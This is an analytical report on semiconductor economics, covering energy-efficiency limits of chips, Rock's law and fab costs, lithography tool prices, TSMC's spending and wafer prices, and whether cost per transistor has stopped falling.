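Intel was counting on better transistors to close the gap. In November 2001 it announced a new transistor structure and new materials meant to reduce heat. It was also developing "sleep transistors" that cut off idle circuits. According to Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*, the Intel researcher Shekhar Borkar expected these to reduce total power by 10–20%, but the plans required a many-fold reduction.

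An earlier forecast missed in the opposite direction. In 1989 Gelsinger and his colleagues predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 had 42 million and ran six times as fast. Both forecasts came close on transistor count by extending the past trend, but they missed the clock speed by a factor of six or more. Clock speed depended on voltage, heat and design choices as well as transistor size, so its past growth was much weaker evidence about its future. By 2009 the industry's official roadmap projected that the clock speed of the fastest processors would double at most once a decade.

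Total performance did better than clock speed. Gelsinger had also predicted a trillion operations a second for 2010. In 2008 AMD's Radeon HD 4870, a graphics chip with just under a billion transistors, exceeded that at 0.75 GHz by doing many calculations in parallel.

### How little energy a calculation can take

With clock speeds stalled and cooling limited, a chip's performance depends on how many operations it gets from each joule of energy. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Under Dennard's rule, if k = 1.4 and a generation lasts two years, energy efficiency doubles every 1.4 years when the voltage falls and every 4.1 years when it doesn't. The close match before 2000 is partly coincidence, since that period began with vacuum tubes. Efficiency after 2000 probably improved faster than the rule predicts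 because of better design and small further cuts in voltage.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how far efficiency can go with conventional chips. They considered 4-bit numbers, the coarsest kind in common use for AI, because these take the least energy to multiply. Their model adds two costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²)

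Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit, and a reliable switch needs at least ten times that. The paper's estimate covers 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. For the wires, it is based on the assumptions that voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 V and that capacitance per metre, which had barely changed in 15 years, could improve at most tenfold. Leakage turned out to be negligible in most cases.

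Drawing values at random from these ranges many times gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, with one standard deviation being a factor of five either way. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. That is about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

Newer chips are closer to the limit, but how close depends on the precision of the arithmetic. NVIDIA rates the version of Blackwell in its GB200 systems at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 10^16 on 4-bit numbers, at 1,200 watts. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises 5 × 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a peak figure that ordinary work won't reach. The last row of the table assumes that Rubin draws 2,000 watts.

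| Chip | Precision | FLOP per joule | Factor below the estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 |
| Blackwell (2024–2025) | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 | 140 |
| Blackwell (2024–2025) | 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^12 | 560 |
| Rubin (2026), if it draws 2,000 W | 4-bit | 2.5 × 10^13 | 190 |

Blackwell looks four times further from the limit at 4 bits than at 16 bits because it runs only 4 times as fast, while the model allows a 16-fold gain. Much of a real chip's energy goes on moving and controlling data, and shorter numbers reduce that energy much less than they reduce the energy used for multiplying.

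Ho and colleagues' model leaves out most data movement because it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. By their own figures, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes roughly 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so their efficiency limit is higher than a complete system could reach. EEPower's *Running Out of Power for Data Centers* estimates the practical minimum for a whole system at about 10^−17 joules per bit. If an operation handles 30 to 300 bits, that allows 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, somewhat below Ho and colleagues' limit for 4-bit numbers.

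The limit could be too strict because it also assumes digital chips that lose the energy of every switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which recover part of that energy, could in principle beat the limit, but they would need a substantially different kind of chip.

If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips will reach the estimated limit of 207 times the H100's efficiency around 2043, about 21 years after the H100. If the limit is one standard deviation lower or higher, the date moves to about 2037 or 2049. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10^22 operations on 16-bit numbers at the limit, compared with 5 × 10^19 on an H100. Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running a $30,000 H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, so the chip's price would have to fall tenfold before electricity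 cost as much as the hardware.

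## Rock's law: what a chip factory costs

Buyers of AI chips spend far more on the hardware than on the electricity to run it, and part of the hardware's price goes towards the factories that make it. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory, or fab, doubles every four years, which is a rise of 19% a year. Some writers apply the law only to the equipment inside a fab and others to the whole fab, and the record supports one claim better than the other.

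### Tools or factories

The law was in print under Rock's name by December 2003, when *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, said that the cost of semiconductor tools doubles every four years. A computer science lecture page from Northern Illinois University also limits the law to equipment. Most recent accounts, including Conversable Economist and an article on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, apply it to the whole plant.

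Equipment accounts for most of the cost of a fab, so the total equipment bill and the cost of the fab rise roughly together. The price of a single machine may not rise with them, because the bill also depends on how many machines the fab needs. Chips with more layers need more passes through the machines, so a fab may need more machines, and its bill can rise even if prices stay the same. Faster machines, or larger wafers with more chips on each, reduce the number needed.

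It is also unclear when Rock made his observation. Conversable Economist dates it to around the time of Moore's 1965 article. That looks too early, because Moore said in 1995 that he had recently begun to worry about rising costs. The IET, a British engineering institution, places it in the late 1990s. Moore discussed the cost trend at length in talks in 1995 and 1997, but mentioned neither Rock nor a four-year doubling.

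### The factory that cost $12,000

Two figures often quoted with Rock's law come from the 1995 talk. Moore recalled that when Intel set up its first production line in 1968, a piece of equipment cost about $12,000, whether a furnace or a machine for exposing wafers. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million in "a couple of years". That would be a thousandfold rise in about 29 years, or a doubling every 2.9 years, considerably faster than Rock's law.

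The IET presents these figures as the cost of fitting out an entire fab, which supposedly rose from $12,000 in the late 1960s to $12 million in the late 1990s and is now well above $12 billion. Moore's other figures rule this out. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, told software and hardware developers that Intel's first $3 million paid for its development and manufacturing facilities, all the equipment in them and its first products. By 1995 he was already describing plants costing only a billion dollars as a thing of the past. The IET's numbers also contradict the law they are meant to illustrate, since a millionfold rise in under sixty years would mean that costs doubled about every three years.

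A 1997 tool also processed more silicon per hour than a 1968 one. Moore noted that machines handled about as many wafers per hour as in 1968, but the wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, which is 16 times the area. The price of the equipment needed to process a given area of silicon per hour therefore rose about 62-fold, doubling every 4.9 years. US consumer prices rose about 4.6-fold over the same period, so after inflation the doubling time was nearly eight years.

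### What a leading plant has cost since 1970

According to SemiWiki, a fab cost about $4 million in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In his 1997 talk, Moore put the cost of Intel's usual size of plant, which starts 10,000 wafers a week, at $2–2.5 billion for the 250 nm generation. MIT Technology Review's *The High Cost of Upholding Moore's Law* (2010) put a new leading-edge fab at $3–5 billion. SemiWiki's recent examples are two Intel fabs in Arizona, projected at $15 billion each, and a Samsung fab in Taylor, Texas, projected at $25 billion.

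The table compares these with a four-year doubling from $4 million in 1970. The last column uses the middle of each range.

| Year | Cost of a new leading plant | Rock's law from 1970 | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | $4 million | $4 million | |
| 1997 | $2–2.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 3 years |
| 2010 | $3–5 billion | $4 billion | about 16 years |
| 2024 | $15–25 billion | $46 billion | 6 years |

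Between 1970 and 2010 the cost of a chip factory rose about a thousandfold, or ten doublings in forty years, which matches Rock's rate. But the growth was uneven. The cost doubled every three years until the late 1990s, when plants cost about five times what the law implies, and then hardly grew for more than a decade. Inflation explains only part of the slowdown. It averaged about 5.4% a year from 1970 to 1997 and 2.5% after that, but even after adjusting for inflation, the doubling time rose from about 4 years to about 12.

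A forecast made from the late 1990s was therefore far too high. In 1995 Moore expected construction of a $3 billion plant to begin by 1998. Seven doublings would raise that cost to $384 billion by 2026, 15 to 25 times what the Intel and Samsung plants cost. A forecast starting from the $4 million plant would have been much closer, at $46 billion for 2024, or two to three times the actual cost.

### The same capacity, 28 years apart

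Plants have changed in size as well as cost, so it is fairer to compare the costs of plants with the same capacity. Moore's standard unit was a plant that starts 5,000 wafers a week, which he called very small.

Moore's own figures for a plant making 5,000 wafers a week don't agree. In 1995 he showed a chart of estimated costs for that capacity and, while discussing it, said plants would soon cost $3 billion. In 1997 he put the same capacity at $1.2–1.3 billion on the 250 nm process, or about $2 billion for the next generation if the industry moved to 300 mm wafers. Most likely, the $2 billion and $3 billion plants in the 1995 talk were of Intel's usual size, with twice that capacity. The 1997 figure is the better starting point because Moore gave the cost for both sizes of plant.

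TSMC said in December 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together cost about $40 billion and make more than 600,000 wafers a year. That is about 11,500 wafers a week, or about $17 billion for each 5,000 wafers of weekly capacity. Arizona is an expensive place to build, though. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a fab with the same capacity for TSMC's newest generation, 2 nm, costs about $28 billion, or $12 billion for each 5,000 wafers a week.

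Both cost a small fraction of the $384 billion that Rock's law gives for Moore's $3 billion plant. The wafers are also 300 mm across, compared with 200 mm in Moore's 250 nm plants, so a plant that starts 5,000 a week processes 2.25 times the area of silicon. The table gives the doubling times that would take each of Moore's starting points to $12 billion in 2025.

| How the cost is measured | From $1.25 billion in 1997 | From $3 billion in 1998 |
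|---|---|---|
| Dollars of the day | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| After inflation | 12 years | 26 years |
| After inflation, per area of silicon | 25 years | cost fell slightly |

With the Arizona plants as the endpoint, the first column becomes 7, 10 and 17 years. The best estimate is therefore that the cost of a plant for a given number of wafers has doubled every seven to nine years since the late 1990s, before adjusting for inflation. This is about half as fast as Rock's law predicts. After adjusting for inflation, equipping a plant to process a given area of silicon now costs two to three times what it did in 1997. Each square millimetre now holds thousands of times as many transistors, so transistors can become cheaper while plants become more expensive.

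These estimates depend on a few announced budgets, and companies have reasons to quote large ones. A high figure helps when they ask for subsidies, and a headline sum can cover several buildings or equipment that the company will install years later. The difference between $12 billion and $17 billion for the same capacity gives a fair idea of the uncertainty.

### The price of a lithography machine

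Ross's version of the law, which is about tools, fits the long record better. The most expensive tool in a modern fab is the scanner that prints patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer lines. The IET gives a price of about $200 million for a scanner and more than $350 million for the next generation. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry* gives a price of over $400 million for a machine with the new High-NA optics.

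The price of a lithography machine rose from $12,000 in 1968 to $200 million in 2025, doubling every 4.1 years, or every 3.8 years if the 2025 price is taken as $400 million. Both rates are very close to Rock's. As with plants, the early growth was much faster. The price doubled every 2.9 years up to 1997, when Moore's figure was $12 million, and every 5.5 to 7 years from then to 2025. At the earlier pace, a scanner would now cost more than $9 billion.

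The match also overstates how well Rock's law fits, because it compares different kinds of tools. Moore's $12,000 would buy almost any tool in the 1968 plant, while an EUV scanner is the most expensive tool in a modern one, and most others cost far less. A leading fab needs about ten EUV scanners, according to the IET, as well as older and cheaper ones. Ten at $200 million each cost $2 billion. In 1997, Moore expected a whole 5,000-wafer plant using 300 mm wafers to cost that much.

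Industry estimates of the price of new tools have tended to be too low. In 2003, when no EUV machine was in production, Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* mentioned an expected price of $50 million. Chipmakers began using EUV for volume manufacturing in 2019. A machine now costs $200 million, which is four times the 2003 estimate, or about 2.3 times after inflation.

In 1995, Moore doubted that conventional optics could go below 180 nm, and he would not extrapolate the price of tools any further because he did not know what would replace those optics. Engineers then kept conventional optics going for another two decades, for instance by printing one layer in several passes. That may be one reason costs rose so slowly in the 2000s, since chipmakers could put off buying an entirely new kind of machine.

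### Can revenue keep up?

In 1995 Moore worried that costs were rising far faster than the industry's revenue. Chipmakers had previously made up the difference by raising yields and keeping machines busier, but he thought there was little left to gain that way. He argued that revenue couldn't grow faster either. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On the trend at the time, they would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025, and would equal the entire world economy by mid-century. Since that is impossible, sales growth had to slow, and Moore concluded that money would increasingly determine the pace of technical progress.

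An article from about 1997, *limits of computing*, reported that a growing number of industry commentators expected the cost of new chip factories to flatten Moore's curve before any technological obstacle did.

Moore was right that sales growth had to slow. By his account in 1997, sales had grown by about 20% a year for thirty years. From 1995 to 2025 they grew by only 6% a year, from about $144 billion to $792 billion. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the industry's actual share was about 0.7%, compared with 10% on the extrapolation. The share was roughly 0.5% in 1995, 2005, 2019 and 2023, and nearly all of the increase came in 2024 and 2025, during the boom in AI chips.

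Moore also said that a share much above 1% would surprise him, but that may still happen. *Powering AI*, an industry article from EMSNow, includes a forecast that yearly revenue from chips for AI data centres could pass $1.2 trillion by 2028, nearly ten times the level four years earlier. That would be about 0.9% of world output before counting any other chips. The forecast depends on AI companies continuing to raise their spending at an extraordinary rate, and much of the revenue would go to chip designers such as NVIDIA, which don't build fabs.

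Moore was less right about costs outrunning revenue. They did, but by a much smaller margin than in the trends he was looking at. In 1997 one of Intel's standard plants cost about 1.6% of the industry's yearly sales. In 2025 a 2 nm plant of similar capacity costs about 3.5%. If plant costs had followed Rock's law from 1997, the figure would be 36%, and hardly anyone could afford to build a plant.

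Technical progress had slowed only modestly by this measure, and in 1997 Moore himself was struck by how well the industry had managed to "swallow these huge increases in capital". The industry did not have to pay for ever more of the newest plants. Fewer companies built them, and each had more revenue to spend. For TSMC, the largest manufacturer, a new plant has become slightly easier to afford. A $4 billion fab cost about 30% of its 2010 revenue of about $13 billion, while a $28 billion fab costs about 23% of its 2025 revenue of about $122 billion.

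### TSMC's capital spending

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2020 that the difficulty of making smaller transistors was making the industry's capital spending and talent costs grow at an "unsustainable rate". TSMC's annual results since then allow a partial check of this claim, because no company spends more on leading-edge plants for contract customers.

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
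|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17.2 billion | $45.5 billion | 38% |
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | $56.8 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |

TSMC's spending grew by 19% a year from 2020 to 2025, doubling every four years. The match with Rock's law is a coincidence, because the company's total budget depends on how many plants it builds as well as on what each one costs. Revenue grew faster, at 22% a year. In January 2026 TSMC announced plans to spend $52–56 billion that year, at least a quarter more than in 2025.

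So for the market leader the growth has been sustainable, at least for five years. In 2021, when spending jumped by three quarters, TSMC put more than half its revenue into plants and equipment, and anyone who extended that year's trend would have expected a crisis. But that share then fell by 20 percentage points in three years, and it has stayed within or close to the 30–50% range that Conversable Economist describes as typical.

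TSMC's results can't show that CSET was wrong about the industry as a whole. Intel and Samsung face similar costs per plant with much smaller contract-manufacturing businesses. TSMC's revenue growth has also depended heavily on AI. If demand for AI chips fell, TSMC would still bear the cost of the plants it had built.

### Three companies at the leading edge

Around 2000, more than twenty companies made logic chips on the most advanced processes. In 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nm on a commercial scale, according to Wong and Plummer's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. Two other large contract manufacturers, UMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete below 10 nm. UMC now invests in older processes for specialised products such as sensors and power management, where a plant costs far less. GlobalFoundries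 stopped work on its 7 nm process in 2018.

A fab's fixed costs put companies with fewer orders at a disadvantage. Suppose a company spreads the $28 billion for a 2 nm plant over five years of production at 600,000 wafers a year. It has to earn about $9,300 per wafer just to pay for the plant. If the plant runs half full, that becomes $18,700, but the company still has to sell its wafers at about the same price as its rivals. Brian Krzanich, then in charge of Intel's manufacturing, told MIT Technology Review that "the most expensive thing on the planet is a half-empty fab". The leader gets the most orders, fills its plants and can afford the next generation, while its rivals have to pay for similar equipment with fewer orders.

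Even three companies may be too many. Intel warned investors in July 2025 that it might halt or abandon its planned 14A generation if it failed to win a large outside customer. There are also two possible newcomers, both with government backing. China's SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips in quantity since 2023 without EUV machines, which export controls keep it from buying. Japan's Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027.

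Governments have taken on some of the cost for established firms too. In 2024 the United States agreed to give TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona plants, which then had a combined budget of more than $65 billion, and the company can also claim a tax credit. Subsidies let a company build a plant that its own sales would not justify, though the plant is no cheaper to build. A forecast of plant construction therefore has to allow for politics as well as revenue.

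Rock's law, in either version, is about the newest plants and tools, which are a small part of the industry. Wong and Plummer report that processes below 10 nm made up less than 5% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2019. AI chips need the newest plants and tools, but cars, household appliances and weapons mostly use chips from older plants, whose owners may have paid off the equipment long ago.

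### Years from plan to product

Recent American projects show how much fab construction times can vary. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began and four and a half after the announcement.

Samsung began building in Taylor in 2022 and planned to open the plant in 2024, but later moved the opening to 2026. When Intel announced two fabs in Ohio in January 2022, it expected production to begin in 2025. In February 2025 it pushed the first back to 2030 or 2031. Both companies were short of customers for their newest processes, and slowing construction was cheaper than finishing a plant that would stand half empty.

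A process generation lasts two or three years, so a manufacturer has to order a plant for the next generation before the current one has paid for itself. Moore said in 1997 that Intel could use any one process to make a given product for only a couple of years before it had to refit the factory. The equipment can sometimes be reused for the next process, which reduces the cost.

The delay also makes near-term capacity easier to forecast than capacity ten years ahead. A leading-edge plant approved in late 2026 will probably not make chips in volume before 2029 or 2030, so nearly all the new plants that can supply AI chips before then are already under construction. Until those plants open, manufacturers can raise output mainly by adding machines to existing buildings, converting older production lines and improving yields.

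## Cost per transistor: the two laws combined

Chip plants can cost more with every generation while transistors get cheaper, as long as each new plant makes enough more transistors than the last. Combining Moore's law with Rock's law shows how many more it must make.

Suppose each new plant processes as many wafers as the last one, of the same size and with the same yield. If the cost of a plant doubles every R years, it multiplies by 2^(t/R) over t years. If density doubles every M years, the plant's output of transistors multiplies by 2^(t/M). Dividing the first by the second gives the change in capital cost per transistor, the share of the plant's cost that each transistor has to pay back:

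change in capital cost per transistor over t years = 2^(t/R − t/M)

If the cost of a plant doubles every four years (Rock's law) and the number of transistors it makes doubles every two (Moore's law), then after a decade the plant costs 5.7 times as much and makes 32 times as many transistors. The capital cost per transistor is then 18% of what it was, having halved every four years, so Rock's law does not by itself make transistors more expensive. In general, if plant cost doubles every R years and transistor output every M years, the capital cost per transistor halves every MR/(R − M) years, and it stops falling once M reaches R.

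| Plant cost doubles every | Density doubles every | Capital cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | halves every 4 years |
| 4 years | 3 years | halves every 12 years |
| 4 years | 4 years | stays the same |
| 8 years | 2.7 years | halves every 4 years |
| 8 years | 9 years | rises by 1% a year |

The fourth row is close to the long-term record. The cost of a plant for a fixed number of wafers has doubled every seven to nine years since the late 1990s, and density has doubled every 2.7 years on average since 1971. Both rates are slower than the laws predict, but the capital cost per transistor has fallen at roughly the rate the two laws together predict.

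The last row uses the pace of TSMC's density gains since 2020. Density growth has slowed so much that the capital cost of a transistor would now take nine years to halve even if plants stopped getting more expensive.

### Costs outside the formula

Capital is only part of what a buyer pays for. According to Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, CSET's analysis of TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018 put depreciation (the part of a plant's cost charged against each year's income) at about 25% of revenue and operating profit at 36%. The rest went on costs such as blank wafers, labour, maintenance, electricity, chemicals and research. Any of these can rise faster or slower than the cost of the plant.

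More process steps raise the cost of both materials and machines. TSMC's 5 nm process prints up to 14 layers with EUV light. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports a rule of thumb from ASML that each of those layers needs one scanner for every 45,000 wafers a month. At that volume, 14 layers would need 14 scanners, which would cost about $1.7 billion at the 2020 price of $120 million each.

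Yield can matter as much as density. If the share of working dies rises from 60% to 90%, each working transistor costs a third less, the same saving that TSMC's entire density gain from 5 nm to 2 nm would bring at a constant wafer price. TSMC's customers bear most of the risk of low yield because they buy whole wafers, including the dies that don't work. *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* (Tom's Hardware) reports that TSMC may compensate a customer when yield falls 10–15% short of the agreed target, and that Apple is rumoured to be the only customer that pays per chip.

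Larger wafers also spread the cost of each step over more dies, but the industry has not moved beyond 300 mm wafers.

The cost of designing a chip doesn't depend on how many the plant makes, so it adds the most to the cost of each chip when sales are small. A $500 million design adds $5 to each chip if the company sells 100 million of them and $50 if it sells 10 million. A new node can therefore make transistors cheaper for a phone maker but more expensive for a firm with a niche product.

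### How fast costs can rise

In *Moore's Law 101*, Hutcheson asks how much costs can grow without stopping progress. He reports that when the industry drew up its first national technology roadmap, Moore believed growth would not suffer as long as the cost per function (here, per transistor) fell by at least 30% with every doubling of transistors.

A die with C transistors that cost m each costs C × m. One node later, the same area holds 2C transistors, and each may cost up to 0.7m. The die can then cost 1.4 × C × m, so the cost of a given area of silicon can rise by 40% per node. That 40% has to cover all increases in cost, including those for the plant, materials and labour. The cost can rise further if each wafer has more good dies. Moving from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers gives 2.25 times the area, so the cost of a wafer could have risen 3.15-fold if the move coincided with a new node.

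Moore's condition matches Rock's law almost exactly. If density doubles every two years and plant cost every four, the capital cost per transistor falls to 2^(−1/2), or 71%, of its previous value with each doubling of density. If plant costs had risen any faster, the condition would have failed unless savings elsewhere made up the difference.

The 40% allowance depends on density doubling at each node, which no longer happens. TSMC's move from 3 nm to 2 nm raises density by about 15%, roughly a fifth of a doubling. Scaled to that gain, Moore's condition requires the cost per transistor to fall by 7%, so the cost of a wafer can rise by only 7%.

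### Wafer prices from 16 nm to 2 nm

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. The most widely quoted estimates for the older nodes come from a 2020 CSET model, whose results *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces. CSET estimated how much TSMC had invested in plant for each wafer it could process in a year, calculated how much of that investment was used up by production in 2020, and assumed that this amount was a quarter of the wafer price at every node. To compare nodes, it priced a hypothetical chip with 90.7 billion transistors, which would measure 610 mm² at 5 nm. Dividing the chip's price by 90.7 gives the price of a billion working transistors.

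The 3 nm and 2 nm figures below are press estimates or calculations from them, and actual prices vary by customer. The calculations use TSMC's density gains for a typical mix of circuits (1.3 times from 5 nm to 3 nm and 1.15 times from 3 nm to 2 nm) and assume the same yield as in CSET's 5 nm estimate.

| Node | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $3.65 | CSET model for 2020 |
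| 10 nm | $5,992 | $3.02 | CSET model for 2020 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $2.57 | CSET model for 2020 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $2.62 | CSET model for 2020 |
| 3 nm, low | $19,500 | $2.32 | press estimate |
| 3 nm, high | $26,000 | $3.09 | press estimate |
| 2 nm, low | $23,000 | $2.38 | 15% above a $20,000 wafer at 3 nm |
| 2 nm, high | $30,000 | $3.10 | press estimate |

From 16 nm to 5 nm, the price of a wafer more than quadrupled, but the price of a transistor fell by 28%. All of that drop came before the move to 5 nm. The hypothetical chip used for this comparison is only a unit of measurement, because at 16 nm it would cover about 3,000 mm², several times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. A 16 nm wafer would yield about 12 of them.

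The small rise in cost per transistor from 7 nm to 5 nm is probably an artefact of the model. Jones objected that CSET wrote off a quarter of the remaining investment each year, while TSMC spreads the cost of equipment evenly over five years and of buildings over ten. Even a new plant therefore loses less than 20% of its value in a year. With a 20% rate for both nodes and the rest of CSET's model unchanged, a 5 nm transistor is about a third cheaper than a 7 nm one. Jones concluded that CSET's prices were too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. His company sells a rival cost model, but his point about TSMC's accounting is easy to check.

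Rumoured launch prices lead to an estimate between the two. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists $10,000 per wafer for 7 nm in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nm in 2020. At those prices, and with the density gain in CSET's model, a 5 nm transistor would have cost about 10% less at launch than a 7 nm transistor did at its launch.

Most sources support the lower price for 3 nm. Digital Trends' *TSMC might set up a price hike* gave about $19,500 in July 2026, and Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000 with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives a higher 3 nm average of $25,000–27,000.

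The disagreement over the price of a 3 nm wafer matters because reports give the 2 nm price as a percentage increase over it. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites one report that a 2 nm wafer costs 10–20% more than a 3 nm one and another that it costs at least 50% more. A 2 nm price of $30,000 fits both, since it is 15% above a 3 nm price of $26,000 and 50% above one of $20,000. In the first case 2 nm transistors cost the same as 3 nm ones, and in the second they cost about a third more. If the 10–20% increase applies to a $20,000 wafer, the 2 nm price is nearer $23,000 and the cost per transistor is again unchanged.

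None of these combinations meets Moore's condition at 2 nm. Depending on the combination, a billion transistors cost $2.30 to $3.10, about the same as at 5 nm in 2020. US consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so even the highest estimate is about $2.45 in 2020 money. After inflation, a 2 nm transistor is therefore cheaper than a 5 nm one was in 2020, by about 6% on the highest estimate and more than a quarter on the lowest.

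### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

Many engineers say transistors stopped getting cheaper at the 28 nm generation of the early 2010s. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims mentions an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for more than a decade. Milind Shah of Google popularized the claim in 2023 with a chart on which the cost is roughly flat from 28 nm onwards.

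Wafer prices did begin to rise faster around then. TechPowerUp's *Alleged Prices of TSMC Silicon Wafers Appear* (2020) noted that they rose little between 90 nm and 20 nm. In the rumoured prices from Tom's Hardware, a wafer on a new node went from $2,000 in 2004 to $3,000 in 2014, then to $16,000 in 2020. The price rose at a rate that would double it every 17 years in the first period and every 2.5 years in the second. Density was also doubling about every 2.5 years in the second period, so the formula would predict a plateau in cost per transistor.

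Estimated prices for Apple's phone chips suggest, by contrast, that the cost per transistor has fallen. Ben Bajarin of the analyst firm Creative Strategies used a supply-chain report to estimate that Apple paid $5,000 for a 28 nm wafer of A7 chips, released in 2013, and $18,000 for a 3 nm wafer of A18 Pro chips in 2024. The price per square millimetre rose from $0.07 to $0.25, but the number of transistors per chip rose from 1 billion to 20 billion. If both dies measured 100 mm², within the 80–125 mm² range of Apple's phone chips, the cost of a billion transistors fell from $7 to $1.25, halving every 4.4 years on average.

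That estimate is biased towards a fall, because Apple probably pays less than other customers. Using the $3,000 rumoured for a 28 nm wafer and TechNode's $26,000 for 3 nm, the same calculation gives a fall from about $4.20 to $1.80. On these figures the price per transistor at least halved after 28 nm, so it does not seem to have stayed flat from that node for large phone-chip orders.

The timing of Apple's gains makes the two sides easier to reconcile. Density improved most in the chips of 2017 (86%, at 10 nm) and 2018 (69%, at 7 nm), and much less after that. Both Apple's chips and CSET's model fit a cost per transistor that fell more slowly until about 2018 and then levelled off. Estimates that the plateau began at 28 nm probably include more of the costs that a large buyer can spread over many chips, such as design, or measure each node when it was new and its yields were poor.

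In the mid-2010s Intel executives responded to the plateau claim by showing investors charts in which the company's cost per transistor kept falling, because the area of a transistor shrank faster than the cost per square millimetre rose. At its 10 nm generation Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of 14 nm. That is about 1.4 doublings, so under Moore's condition the cost of a given area could rise about 1.6-fold. But the argument relied on forecasts, and 10 nm reached volume production in 2019, about three years late. A plant that cannot make good chips on schedule has a much higher cost per transistor than planned.

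TSMC has mostly defended its progress on grounds other than cost per transistor. In 2019 Godfrey Cheng, its head of global marketing, argued in a company blog post that Moore's law was alive because density was still increasing, which does not settle whether cost per transistor is still falling. The company's newer transistors also perform better. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives the gains expected from 3 nm to 2 nm as 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power. CSET argued in 2020 that such improvements were the only justification for the rising cost of continuing Moore's law. A data centre operator short of electricity may willingly pay more for transistors that use less of it.

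### Prices for what a chip can do

Economists measure the price of a chip's performance rather than the cost of a transistor. The usual price index, called a matched-model index, tracks the price of the same product from one period to the next. It works badly when a chip keeps its launch price until a better one replaces it. Suppose a processor sells for $300 throughout its life, and its successor also sells for $300 but is 40% faster. The index shows no price decline, although buyers now pay 29% less per unit of performance.

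A hedonic index corrects for this. Economists gather prices and performance scores for many chips, estimate how much buyers pay for extra performance, and calculate how the price of a chip of constant quality changes over time.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel applied the hedonic method to Intel's processors in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018). The US producer price index showed processor prices barely falling in the years around 2010, but their hedonic index fell by roughly 40% a year. They found that Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of its chips as they aged, which biased the government's matched-model index.

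In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Kenneth Flamm found that quality-adjusted prices were still falling but much more slowly than around 2000, and that other evidence on manufacturing costs also pointed to a slowdown.

Much of the disagreement is over data. Large customers don't pay list prices, and a benchmark that rewards extra cores will show faster progress than a single-threaded one. Neither study can settle whether transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm, because designers can raise performance per transistor and manufacturers can change their margins.

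The price of a transistor and the price of a calculation can move in opposite directions, as they have in AI chips. NVIDIA's P100, which has 15.3 billion transistors, cost about $370 per billion transistors, and its H100 about $425, a rise of 14%. Yet Epoch AI found that computing per dollar rose 17-fold between the two chips, which means the price of a calculation fell by 94%. At the wafer prices above, the processed silicon in an H100 die would cost only a few hundred dollars, so the cost of transistors explains little of what NVIDIA charges.

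### When prices rise and costs fall

TSMC's costs for a node usually drop sharply after five years, when it has finished writing off the equipment. Jones estimates that the cost of making a wafer then falls by more than half, and that manufacturers typically keep part of the saving. If a wafer sells for $16,000 and costs $8,000 to make, halving the cost and raising the price by 10% increases the manufacturer's gross margin, the share of the price left after manufacturing costs, from 50% to 77%. The manufacturer then spends half as much on each transistor, while the customer pays 10% more for it.

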